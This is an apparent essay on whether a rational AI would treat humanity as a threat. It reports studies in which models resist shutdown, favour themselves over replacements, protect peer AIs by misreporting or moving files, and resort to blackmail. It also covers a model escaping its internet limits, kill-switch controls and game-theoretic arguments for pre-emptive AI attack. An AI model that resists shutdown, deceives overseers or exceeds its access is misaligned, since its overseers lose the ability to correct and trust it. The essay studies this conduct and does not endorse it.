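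Thorstad adds that clear instructions worked even when models learned that their operators would wipe them and install a more capable system. But Chin reports that Palisade's models resisted shutdown more when they learned that they would never run again. Both findings could be correct. The prospect of permanent shutdown may affect a model's choice when it isn't sure which instruction takes priority, but a clear instruction may outweigh that prospect.

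DeepMind's results are good evidence that these models don't have a wish to survive that overrides what users tell them. They are weaker evidence against instrumental self-preservation. A model that gets around a shutdown to finish its maths problems is following Bostrom's four steps on a small scale. It stops when users clarify their instructions because its goal came from those instructions. A goal acquired in training might not change so easily. Thorstad also points out that letting the models keep running would have harmed nobody, so the test doesn't show what they would do in a dangerous situation.

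### Models that judge their own replacement

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested models without giving them a task that a shutdown would interrupt. They wrote 1,000 scenarios with test scores for an AI system in use and for a possible replacement, which on average scored up to five percentage points higher. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the current system and once as the replacement. It showed self-preservation bias if it recommended keeping the current system when it was that system, but replacing it when it was the replacement. A model that gave the same recommendation in both roles counted as consistent, whichever system it chose.

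Of the 23 models, 13 showed the bias in more than 40% of scenarios. As the current system, they often brought up switching costs and risks that the scenario didn't mention, and then dismissed the same costs when they were the replacement. The rates differed widely between developers:

| Developer | Model | Rate of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% |
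| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 20.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% |
| Mistral | Mistral-Nemo | 76.9% |
| xAI | Grok 4 Fast | 77.7% |

Capability doesn't explain these differences. On a test of graduate-level science, GPT-5.2 scored 90% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 83%, while Mistral-Nemo scored 35%. Letting a model reason for longer usually reduced the bias. For Qwen3-30B, it was 77% in the version that answers directly and 33% in the version that reasons first. If the bias came from working out that survival is useful, we would expect more reasoning to strengthen it. But reasoning may also help a model identify what the researchers are looking for. When the researchers mentioned that this was an evaluation, the rate for the reasoning version fell to 20%, while the rate for the other version hardly changed.

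The models may also have been arguing for whichever side they were given. Migliarini and colleagues partly address this by asking the same models to judge the scenarios as outsiders. When the replacement was only slightly better, the outsiders often preferred to keep the current system too, which is reasonable because switching has downsides. Overall, though, the models agreed with the outsiders much more when playing the replacement than when playing the current system. Most of the inconsistency therefore came from resisting replacement when they played the current system, although arguing for their assigned side could still explain part of that resistance.

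When the researchers described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the current system, the rate fell from 77% to 68% for the Qwen version that answers directly, and from 33% to 17% for the one that reasons. We would expect this if the models treated a similar successor as a continuation of themselves, but brand loyalty would produce much the same result. In a test with real models' names and scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27%.

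Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate doesn't prove that it weighs the evidence well, either, because in the test with real names it agreed to let nearly any rival replace it, including some with lower scores. A system that agrees so readily would be easy to switch off, but its advice about when to do so wouldn't be much use.

### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether models would also protect each other. The researchers gave eight models tasks, such as grading another AI's work, that could lead to that AI's shutdown. The models learned how the other AI had treated them, but nobody asked them to protect it. All eight sometimes protected it, for example by giving misleading reports, interfering with the shutdown or trying to move its files to safety. The rates reached 99% in some conditions. Rates were higher when the other AI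 had been cooperative, but the models also protected AIs they recognised as uncooperative.

Bostrom's argument doesn't easily explain this, because saving the other AI didn't help the model with its task. In another report by Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest that the models may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or may be copying the human wish to protect others, which is common in their training data. In a later replication, four models protected a human employee facing dismissal about as much as an AI facing shutdown. This fits a general aversion to harm better than a special loyalty among AIs.

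If that explanation is right, a motive we usually think of as good led the models to deceive the people they worked for. But Potter and colleagues also found that models protected themselves more when another AI was present, which an aversion to harming others explains less well.

### Wanting to survive and wanting to finish

An agent that wants only to finish its task and one that also wants to survive will often behave the same way. To distinguish them, Mao calls an agent "existentially indifferent" if it values staying on only to the extent that this helps it achieve its goal. Clip meets this definition, yet it resists its owners when it has a 30% chance of success. Mao accepts that such an agent may act to stay on when it correctly judges that this serves its goal, so Mao also proposes stopping it from considering its own existence when it plans.

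Suppose that another paperclip maker also values its own survival as much as 100,000 paperclips. With a 24% chance of success, Clip would expect 190,000 paperclips from resisting and 200,000 from giving in, so it would give in. The other machine would value resisting at 0.24 × 1,100,000 − 50,000 = 214,000, so it would resist. This difference is hard to detect from outside, but researchers can look for situations in which the two motives lead to opposite actions:

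| Situation | Wants only to finish the task | Wants only to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task is complete | Accepts | Resists |
| A reliable successor will finish the task | Accepts | Resists |
| The task can succeed only if the agent shuts down | Shuts itself down | Resists |
| The agent stays on but has to abandon the task | Resists | Accepts |

DeepMind tried the first of these when it let models finish their maths problems, and they accepted shutdown. Anthropic came close to testing the second in 2025. It gave 16 models access to a fictional company's email, where they discovered that an executive was about to shut them down and was having an affair. Mao reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs when it had no ethical way to prevent the shutdown. Most of the models still tried blackmail in another version, where they had no assigned goal and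 the emails said that the replacement had the same priorities as they did.

This is some of the best evidence that models may have aims beyond finishing a task, but it isn't conclusive. Some models treated self-preservation as important in itself. Others doubted that the replacement would have the same priorities, which would also worry an agent that cared only about its goal. Models may also have been imitating the many human stories in which a character who knows a secret and faces a deadline turns to blackmail.

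Whatever the motive is, training can change how often models act on it. Chin reports that when Anthropic trained Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AIs, blackmail fell from 65% to 19% of runs, and that more recent Claude models almost never blackmail in the original test. In the 2025 experiment, though, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real rather than as a test in its written reasoning. Newer models may therefore have a low rate partly because they are better at recognising tests.

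## Whether billions of emotional people are a threat to such an agent

In the shutdown experiments, only a few operators could turn the model off. But the fearful argument is that a rational machine would consider everyone alive, more than eight billion people, many of them easily frightened or angered, and conclude that they all threaten its goals.

### Threats, obstacles, competitors and bystanders

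A party is a threat to an agent if it is able to seriously set back the agent's goals and is likely enough to do so. How serious the threat is also depends on the agent's exposure, meaning how much it stands to lose. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a saboteur will try to break into Clip's factory and a 20% chance that he will get past the guards if he tries. If this is Clip's only factory and it would lose 1,000,000 paperclips in a break-in, its expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 paperclips. If Clip has a thousand factories and would lose only 1,000 paperclips, its expected loss is 20, so the same saboteur is no longer worth much trouble even though he is equally likely to try and to succeed.

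Obstacles, competitors and bystanders are not threats. A hill on the site where Clip wants to build is an obstacle. A carmaker that outbids Clip for steel is a competitor, because it sets Clip back only by pursuing its own business. A shepherd on another continent who has never heard of Clip is a bystander. The carmaker could become a threat by hiring the saboteur, and the shepherd could become one by voting for a government that bans machines like Clip. The classification also depends on what the agent wants. Guard would regard someone who damaged its flood barriers as a threat, but it would not treat the shepherd as a bystander, because the shepherd's welfare is part of its goal.

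With these distinctions in mind, the argument about humanity goes as follows:

1. People can stop the agent.
2. Enough of them may want to.
3. Their emotions make it impossible to predict who will act, or when.
4. There are too many of them to watch.
5. So it is rational for the agent to treat them all as a threat.

Even if the first four claims are true, the conclusion is stronger than they justify. Airports screen every passenger because they can't tell in advance who is carrying a weapon, but they don't regard passengers as enemies, and they would go out of business without passengers. Similarly, an AI that can't tell which people are dangerous has a reason to take precautions with everyone, but not to conclude that everyone is dangerous.

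### Who could switch it off

Very few people can stop a particular AI system directly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection around the company's most capable models, which it trains without live internet access. One layer is Control Room, a central system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. According to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), every job has an ID, and each time a job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After an order to stop, Control Room refuses all further requests from that job. If Control Room fails, the system refuses every request from every job, so a model that disabled it would also stop itself.

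People can be slow to stop a model even when they have the means. In September 2026, before Control Room existed, one of OpenAI's research models found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically and people were confused about whether it should have. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Only a few people were involved, and their problem was confusion rather than rage or panic.

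Suppose 10,000 people could stop a certain AI. Some work for its developer, others run its data centres or power supply, and a few are officials who could order the rest to act. If each has a 1% chance of trying in a given year, the AI can expect 100 attempts a year. The other eight billion people add nothing to that number if they have no means of harming the AI, even if they all hate it. If each of them has a one in a billion chance per year of finding a way to attack it, they add eight attempts.

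It also matters whether people act independently. If the 10,000 all make up their own minds, at least one will almost certainly try. If they all wait for a single order that has a 1% chance of coming, there is a 99% chance that nobody tries and a 1% chance that everybody does. The expected number of attempts is 100 either way, but the AI has to worry about lone individuals in the first case and about whoever gives the order in the second.

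### Crowds that act through law and war

People can elect a government that sends the police to a data centre they could never get into themselves. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. Sanders and Casar write in their summary of the bill that the department would, among other tasks, "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". They also want the United States to seek a worldwide ban.

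The bill had poor prospects in a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted this kind of oversight. Even so, the calculation about the 10,000 is incomplete, because millions of people with no direct means could use a law like this to decide what those 10,000 do.

Political opposition to AI seems to depend quite heavily on what AI systems do and how fast they improve, so an AI could reduce it by, for example, not breaking into other people's computers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) notes that Casar called for a ban on AI that designs and builds better AI one day after METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that lawmakers stepped up their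 efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill earlier in the year, after AI systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were involved in security incidents.

Good behaviour might not protect such an agent, however. The bill defines superintelligence by its abilities, so it would outlaw even one that had never harmed anyone. *Reason* criticises the bill for banning systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. The fearful argument is right that some people would want to stop the machine whatever it did, and they might one day have the law on their side.

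But they wouldn't need to be emotional. Sanders told the Associated Press that a machine smarter than humans "could act independently of human control". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, supported the bill because he thinks the current path will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Both may be wrong, but they gave reasons, and calm people who shared their beliefs would probably support the bill too.

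A war could also do an AI great harm even if nobody was thinking about the AI, for example if one country bombed another's chip factories. The AI might want to protect itself from the effects, as it might from an earthquake, but people's opinion of it would be irrelevant.

### Whether emotion makes people unpredictable

The economist Thomas Schelling used game theory, the study of choices that depend on what others will choose, to analyse nuclear deterrence. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), he lists several forms of irrationality: inconsistent values, faulty calculation, an inability to receive messages, random influences on a decision, and the confusion of a group whose members want different things. Of these, only random influences necessarily make someone hard to predict. A man who always loses his temper when anyone insults his mother may be irrational, but his friends can predict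 when he will do it.

Economists have studied one kind of angry behaviour in detail with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, can accept or refuse the split, and if they refuse, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept a single cent, so a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing.

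Rotella points out that no society fits the prediction that proposers in the ultimatum game will offer almost nothing and responders will accept every offer. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the money on average and responders refused 16% of offers. Responders refused less often when the sum was larger or their share was bigger.

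The refusals follow a pattern that a selfish proposer could use. *Lower dorsal striatum activation in association with neuroticism*, a study of brain activity during the game, gives refusal rates for different ways of splitting €10. Multiplying what the proposer keeps by the chance that the responder accepts gives the proposer's average takings:

| Proposer keeps | Responder gets | Refusal rate | Proposer's average takings |
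|---|---|---|---|
| €9 | €1 | 88.1% | €1.07 |
| €8 | €2 | 75.8% | €1.94 |
| €7 | €3 | 56.7% | €3.03 |
| €5 | €5 | 5.1% | €4.75 |

A proposer that felt nothing for the responder would do best to offer half. It would need to know only how often people refuse each offer, not what anger feels like. The study also found no significant link between how often people refused and how prone they were to worry and other negative feelings (neuroticism).

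But refusal rates vary between experiments. In *The impact of unfairness experience on cooperative behavior* (2025), responders refused 42% of extremely unfair offers, 13% of moderately unfair ones and 1% of fair ones. Less fair offers were again refused more often, but the rates were much lower. At those rates, the greedy €9 split above would have earned €5.22 on average, more than the €4.95 from the fair €5 split. An agent that had learned about one group of people could therefore make a serious mistake with another.

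It isn't clear how much of this behaviour comes from anger. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* compared the ordinary game with a version in which the proposer keeps the money even if the responder refuses. Responders refused 33.3% of unfair offers in the ordinary game but 6.5% when only they would lose money by refusing. If refusals were just angry outbursts, we would expect about as many in both versions, though the researchers acknowledge that people may feel angrier in the ordinary game. Either way, responders rarely gave up money when doing so wouldn't punish the proposer.

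Anger also tends to follow rules. In *Anger and Enforcement*, Akerlof (2015) develops a theory of when people who see a rule broken become angry and when they excuse it. Witnesses often help enforce the rule by punishing whoever broke it. An outsider who learned a society's rules could therefore predict much of its anger.

### Why a crowd can be easier to predict than a person

Large numbers make this part of the problem easier, because a group's total behaviour can be predicted more accurately than one person's choice. An insurance company can predict quite accurately how many of its customers will crash their cars next year without knowing which ones. Suppose each responder has a 56.7% chance of refusing €3. Predicting one person's choice is then little better than tossing a coin. Among 1,000 people who decide independently, the number of refusals will be between about 536 and 598 in 95%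 of cases. Among a million, the share who refuse will almost always be within a fifth of a percentage point of 56.7%.

Individual moods cancel out in a large crowd, except when many people share the same mood. People often influence each other, as in a bank run, when customers withdraw their money because they see others doing it. A single accident can also change millions of people's minds about AI in the same week.

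An accurate forecast of human behavior may still predict serious trouble for the AI. If 10,000 people each have an independent 1% chance of trying to stop it, the AI can be fairly sure that between 80 and 120 of them will try. If one successful attempt is enough, the AI needs to know which people will try, and it can't work that out from averages.

*Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, an essay by the blogger apxhard, accepts that people are unpredictable but concludes that an AI's safest course would therefore be to keep them content. An AI depends on power stations, water, chip factories and mines, and on the people who run them, and each of these depends on others. The essay argues that no AI could fully map this network, so it could never be sure that a conflict with humans wouldn't destroy something it needed. This is a good point about an AI that still relies on human workers, but it is less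 convincing about one that can replace them gradually and test each replacement before relying on it.

People's unpredictability makes an agent less sure what they will do whether it attacks them or leaves them alone, so unpredictability alone doesn't favour attack.

### How anger can deter an attack

Schelling uses "threat" to mean something one party communicates to another, such as "if you do that, I'll retaliate". Such a threat works only if the other party believes it, and a calm, rational person may have trouble making it believable.

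Suppose a thief is thinking of stealing a bicycle worth £200, and the owner would have to spend £500 to track him down. A purely calculating owner would let the bicycle go, and a thief who can predict this will take it. Now suppose everyone knows that the owner has a terrible temper and would spend the £500 out of fury. The thief leaves the bicycle alone, so the owner keeps it and never has to spend the money.

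Schelling concludes that being "manifestly rational" is not always an advantage in a conflict. Generals have burned bridges behind their own armies to convince the enemy that they could not retreat. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. Pirates gain little by threatening people who cannot pay, so the law could protect victims even though it seems cruel to them. Schelling had also heard that patients in mental hospitals sometimes cultivated a careless attitude to injury, which made them harder to discipline by threats.

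The economist Robert Frank applied this idea to emotions in general. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), he observes that a blush may give away a lie, but being known as someone who blushes is a great advantage when you need people to trust you. In a later book, which Collins (2012) summarises in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, Frank argues that guilt stops people from cheating even when they would gain by it, so others can safely do business with them. Anger makes people punish a cheat even at a loss, so others are less likely to cheat them.

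Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, describe a test of this idea with the ultimatum game. Before the proposer made an offer, the responder sent a written demand and a short video of their face. The responder was really an actress, who looked either angry or neutral. When she demanded 70% of the money, proposers offered more if she looked angry. When she demanded 50%, her expression made no difference, presumably because proposers already believed that she would refuse less than half. So the angry face raised offers by making a doubtful threat believable, not just by intimidating proposers.

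The stakes were only one dollar, so the result may not apply to wars. The experiment also shows that people can display anger strategically, which is a problem for Frank's theory that emotions are reliable signals because they are hard to fake. Collins doubts that they are so hard to fake, since many psychopaths seem trustworthy. Another piece by Collins, *Emotions*, mentions Richard Nixon's "Madman Theory", his plan to make the North Vietnamese believe that he might do anything to end the war. The war went on for years afterwards, so either they didn't believe him or the fear wasn't enough. A superintelligence would probably be better than most of us at spotting faked anger, in which case only real anger would deter it.

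Real anger might make people a threat to such an AI. Suppose an AI seized a country's power grid, and the inhabitants could get rid of it only by destroying the grid, which would also cut power to their own hospitals. Calculating people might accept the AI's control instead, and an AI that expected this would have less to fear from seizing the grid. It would have to be more careful with people who might destroy the grid in a rage.

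### How anger can invite one

Frank's book opens with a massacre in a feud between two American families, the Hatfields and the McCoys. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* describes the killers as irrational and self-defeating. A reputation for revenge may deter some enemies, but once the killing starts, each act of revenge gives the other side a reason for the next. The other side may also strike first if it expects an angry neighbour to attack.

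Whether emotional people threaten such an agent depends on what makes them angry. If they become violent only when attacked, the agent can avoid their violence by not attacking. If they would become violent whatever it did, restraint gains it nothing and it has more reason to attack first. The ultimatum game gives some evidence for the first case. Responders accepted 95% of fair offers in one of the experiments and 99% in the other, so their anger, if it was anger, depended almost entirely on how the proposer treated them. But a fair split of €10 is much easier to recognise than fair treatment by a superintelligence, and some people would see its existence as a provocation.

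Emotion can also make people harder for the agent to deter. Schelling points out that threats fail against someone who can't understand them or can't control himself, such as a small child who keeps hurting the dog. If the agent warned an enraged crowd that it would retaliate, the crowd might not listen. The agent would then have to protect itself another way. It might disarm or kill them, or it might move its computers somewhere they can't reach.

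Schelling adds that deterrence needs some common interest as well as some conflict. Two drivers who meet at a junction both want to go first, but neither wants a crash, so each can influence the other by seeming determined not to brake. If one of them wanted a crash, the threat of one would not stop him. If people and a machine could both lose heavily from a fight, they would share an interest in avoiding it, even if their values had nothing else in common.

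### A humanity without emotions

Rational humans could be a greater threat to the machine than emotional ones, although the fearful argument implies the opposite. If everyone on Earth became perfectly calm and calculating but kept their present goals, including staying alive, they would still have the same power stations, laws and armies. If they judged that a machine was likely to harm them and would soon be too powerful to stop, they would switch it off while they still could. They wouldn't hesitate out of fondness for it or reveal their intentions by shouting about it first.

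Calm people might also plan better than angry ones. *Anger and Strategic Behavior* describes an experiment with a "beauty contest" game. In the usual version, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the average were 50, the best choice would be about 33, but if everyone worked that out, the best choice would be about 22, and so on down to zero. Players the researchers had made angry picked numbers further from this theoretical answer and earned significantly less. Sadness had no such effect. If anger has the same effect outside the laboratory, a superintelligence would find angry people easier to outmanoeuvre than calm ones.

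A calm humanity would be less dangerous in some other ways. It wouldn't attack out of spite, and it would accept any arrangement that left it better off than fighting. It would also find it harder to convince the machine that it would retaliate even if doing so badly harmed itself. Collins notes that calculation can serve some of the purposes Frank assigns to emotion, because people also behave well when they know that others will find out what they did. Whether the machine would rather face calm people or emotional ones depends on how far its goals conflict with theirs. If the conflict is severe, calm people are probably the more dangerous opponents.

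Human emotion therefore adds little support to the argument. People are a threat to the machine mainly if they can stop it and have good reason to, which can be true even when they are calm.

### Whether there are too many people to watch

A powerful AI may be able to watch eight billion people individually, which no human police force could do. In a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, one reader argues that several superintelligent AI police officers for every human would use little energy compared with human bodies.

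If an AI spent 100 watts watching each person, about as much power as a human body uses, it would need 800 billion watts. That is nearly a quarter of the electricity the world now generates, so it would be a very large drain on an AI that relied on today's power stations. But it is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and about two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's total output. Watching only the 10,000 people who could do real damage would take a million watts, which a small power station could supply today.

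The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a similar point in another comment on Soares's essay. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity far below one in a billion, using far less than a trillionth of its resources. But he thinks weaker AI systems might find it hard to make humanity harmless without killing people.

People would probably pose less danger to a machine as it became more powerful. A weak AI that runs in one company's data centre is very vulnerable, but it has little ability to attack anyone. A vastly superior AI would have that ability and almost nothing to fear. The argument that an AI would attack out of fear therefore applies to a machine between these two, strong enough to do enormous harm but too weak to ignore how people would respond. Nobody knows how long a machine would stay in that range, or whether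 it would pass through it at all.

### People as builders of a rival

Soares gives a different reason why even a very powerful AI might see humanity as a threat. People who have just built one superintelligence can probably build another, and the second might stand a chance against the first even if humanity alone would not. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill everyone than to set up surveillance that could catch clever people trying to evade it.

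The argument that people could build a rival AI is better than the one about emotions because it doesn't require anyone to be angry, frightened or hostile. A company might build the rival to sell a better product and never think about the first AI. The argument also doesn't require most people to have the means to hurt the first AI directly. *Instrumental Convergence*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that a rival could destroy the first AI or force it to share the universe's resources. The first AI wouldn't control how soon a rival appeared, so it might have to act before it was ready. The companion applies the same reasoning to a group of AIs that had agreed to share power, since they wouldn't want to divide everything again with a newcomer.

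Hardly anyone can build a superintelligence, because it takes specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and expertise that few people have. An AI that wanted to prevent rivals could therefore monitor the chips and leave most people alone. The companion acknowledges that the AI might instead reach a position in which no future superintelligence could even slightly inconvenience it, but warns that this may not be possible. Another reader of Soares's essay says that destroying human technology would be enough, because eight billion people living like cavemen couldn't build a rival any time soon. That would still threaten most people's lives, since they depend on global supply chains. Soares's argument gives the AI a reason to stop people from building rivals, but it needs further assumptions to show that killing everyone would be the best way to do it.

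Another reply is that rivals are more likely to come from other AIs. A reader of the essay argues that a superintelligence should worry mainly about whether its own successors would share its goals, because it would be much better than humans at building the next generation of machines. This worry might even make it reluctant to build any. The law professor Peter Salib defends a similar conclusion in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026). Developers already rely heavily on AI to build its successors. According to Reason, METR found that the use of AI in research accounts for most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's models.

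Someone answered the reader that even if an AI's own successors were the greater danger, a machine built by humans could still be a danger too. The reader replied that this would be true only if progress slowed soon after the first superintelligence, giving later machines a chance to catch up. If the first machine kept improving quickly, the reader argued, anything people built without its help would be hopelessly behind.

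Which of them is right depends on how large the first machine's lead is. If a second company is only three months behind, the first machine has good reason to worry about that company, and even more about the AI helping it. If the lead is ten years, human engineers are hardly competitors. Soares's argument is therefore strongest early on, when the machine would probably still need people to run its power stations and make its chips.

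A superintelligence that took Soares's argument seriously would support the part of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that stops anyone from building a second superintelligence, but it would object to the part about supervising the destruction of the first.

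## Whether attack, trade or leaving people alone serves it best

An AI that counted people as a threat would still have to decide what to do about them. People live with threats all the time, but the fearful argument depends on the assumption that a rational agent removes them. Countries with hostile neighbours, for example, build defences, sign treaties and trade. Clip could attack people, make deals with them, or leave them alone and accept some risk, and it would do whichever it expected to yield the most paperclips.

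Which of these works best depends partly on what people do, and that depends on what they expect from Clip.

### A game in which both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, analyse the problem as a game between humanity and an AI whose goals differ from its owners' goals. Each side either attacks or holds back. Humans attack by switching the AI off or retraining it. The AI attacks by doing anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. The numbers show how well each side does by its own standards:

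| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI holds back** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

The two sides get the most in total if neither attacks. But whatever humans do, the AI does better by attacking. If they attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If they hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back too. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once, so neither can reward the other later for cooperating.

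The model treats humanity and AIs as two players, each with a single will. Real people disagree, and there may be many AIs, though millions of copies with identical goals might act as one. The model applies only to moderately powerful AIs, which people can't easily control but could still harm. The numbers depend on the assumptions that attacking is much better than being attacked and that fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over.

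Salib and Goldstein think that present law pushes both sides into this game. A company owns its AI, can delete it at will, and has a commercial reason to do so if the AI spends resources on its own aims. If the AI resisted, it would face the police and perhaps the army as well as the company. Threatening to punish the AI would achieve little, because it already expects the company to switch it off.

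The conclusion follows from the numbers, and other numbers would give a different game. They chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. That makes sense for testing a remedy, but it doesn't show that we will face this game.

### What legal rights would change

An obvious remedy is to promise the AI that nobody will delete it. Its owner could still make it work, but would have to treat it somewhat better. Salib and Goldstein suppose that an obedient AI would then get 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AI would obey, since rebelling against such an owner would get it only 1,000.

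This solution is fragile. The AI needs more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and humans need more than 3,000, because leaving the AI alone would already give them that amount. The total to divide must therefore exceed 4,000. Here it is 5,000, but if a one-sided attack had been worth only 3,999 in the original game, no division would satisfy both sides. Humans would also be tempted to go back on their promise, because whatever they give the AI reduces their own share.

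They propose giving AIs three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue people who harm them. An AI could, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Without enforceable contracts, whichever side received its half first could keep it and give nothing in return. Property rights would stop the AI's developer from confiscating its earnings, and the right to sue would make it harder for anyone to extort those earnings by threatening to damage the AI. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be useless, because there might be no court left to enforce it.

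Each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but trading can continue and an attack ends it. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking a peaceful opponent. Salib and Goldstein leave out the tendency to value later gains less, and suggest that including it would generally mean more trades are needed. That is true only for very patient players. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, so attacking is still better. Trade is better only if the reduction is smaller than 0.06% per trade or each trade is worth more.

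There is some evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Research on Indian cities found that those with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Hindus and Muslims could not expect to stop needing each other, as an AI might expect to stop needing humans.

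An AI could also spend its earnings on becoming too strong to need people. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid it to improve itself without human oversight, and would not give it a right to privacy or to copy itself. They argue that rights can't make conflict with a moderately powerful AI more likely, because without rights conflict is practically certain. That argument holds only if the prisoner's dilemma is the right model. If peace were possible without rights, giving an AI the means to grow rich could make conflict more likely.

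### When fear decides the outcome

A one-sided attack is worth 5,000 only if the attacker can use what it seizes. An AI that wrecked the electricity grid, or killed the engineers who keep its chips running, would gain much less. If a one-sided attack were worth only 2,500 to either side, and every other number stayed the same, neither side would attack an opponent it knew to be peaceful, because peace is worth 3,000. But each would still attack an opponent it expected to attack, because attacking would then be worth 1,000 and staying peaceful would be worth nothing.

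Let *p* be the probability, in the AI's view, that humans will attack. If the AI attacks, it can expect 1,000*p* + 2,500(1 − *p*) = 2,500 − 1,500*p*. If it holds back, it can expect 3,000(1 − *p*) = 3,000 − 3,000*p*. Attacking is better when

2,500 − 1,500*p* > 3,000 − 3,000*p*,

which means that 1,500*p* > 500, or *p* > 1/3. The AI should attack only if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that humans will attack it. Humans have the same threshold.

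Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. Each would rather have a share of the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the other will turn up does better to chase a hare alone. Peace is stable if both sides trust each other, but war is also stable if both expect an attack, even though their goals and weapons haven't changed.

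Suppose the AI thinks there is a 20% chance that humans will attack. It expects a payoff of 2,200 from attacking and 2,400 from holding back, so it holds back. Then it reads a government memo that puts the chance of an AI attack at 40%. Officials who believe this should attack, so the AI now expects them to and attacks first. The officials' mistaken estimate has led to a pre-emptive attack, which is one the attacker makes because it expects the other side to attack first.

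The threshold depends on how much each side would gain from a one-sided attack. If the gain is 2,900, a 10% suspicion is enough to justify attacking. If it is 1,000, the suspicion has to exceed 67%. An AI that depended heavily on people would gain less by attacking them, so it could tolerate a lot of hostility from them. Trade also raises the threshold. The game is still a stag hunt with the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. But if trade were worth 10,000 to each side and a one-sided attack 5,000, attacking would be justified only if the suspicion exceeded 83%. They add that giving AIs rights early, while people could still exploit them freely, would be a believable sign that humans mean to cooperate, because humans would be giving up an advantage.

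Trying to control an AI could make it more suspicious. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, report Totschnig's argument that keeping a human-level AI under control might bring about the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Even a short period in which each side could harm the other could push them into war. Mossakowski and Grass would rather reduce control gradually and negotiate. But some kinds of control reduce fear, because people who can inspect an AI's work need to guess less about what it is planning. And if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000 to the AI, trusting it only makes the attack easier.

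### Why both sides could prefer a deal

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states ever fight wars, since war destroys things both sides want. In his analysis, unlike in the two-choice game, the sides can bargain over who gets what.

Suppose an AI and humanity both want the world's electricity and computing power, and count the whole supply as 1. In a war, the AI would have a 0.7 chance of winning everything, but the AI would lose 0.1 and humans 0.2 from the fighting, whoever won. The AI can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war, and humans can expect 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Both would do better with any deal that gives the AI more than 0.6 and leaves humans more than 0.1, which means a share between 0.6 and 0.9 for the AI. At 0.75, each side gets 0.15 more than it could expect from fighting.

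The width of this bargaining range equals the combined cost of the war, here 0.3. Salib and Goldstein describe two evenly matched sides in a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources. Each can expect 40% of the resources from fighting, which leaves 20% to bargain over. As long as war is costly, both sides can gain by avoiding it, even if each is a grave threat to the other.

A more powerful AI could demand better terms, however. Suppose it had a 0.95 chance of winning and would lose only 0.01 by fighting. It would accept no less than 94% of the electricity and computing power, leaving humans at most 6%. People might survive on that, but they would have very little say in anything else.

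### Why deals can still fail

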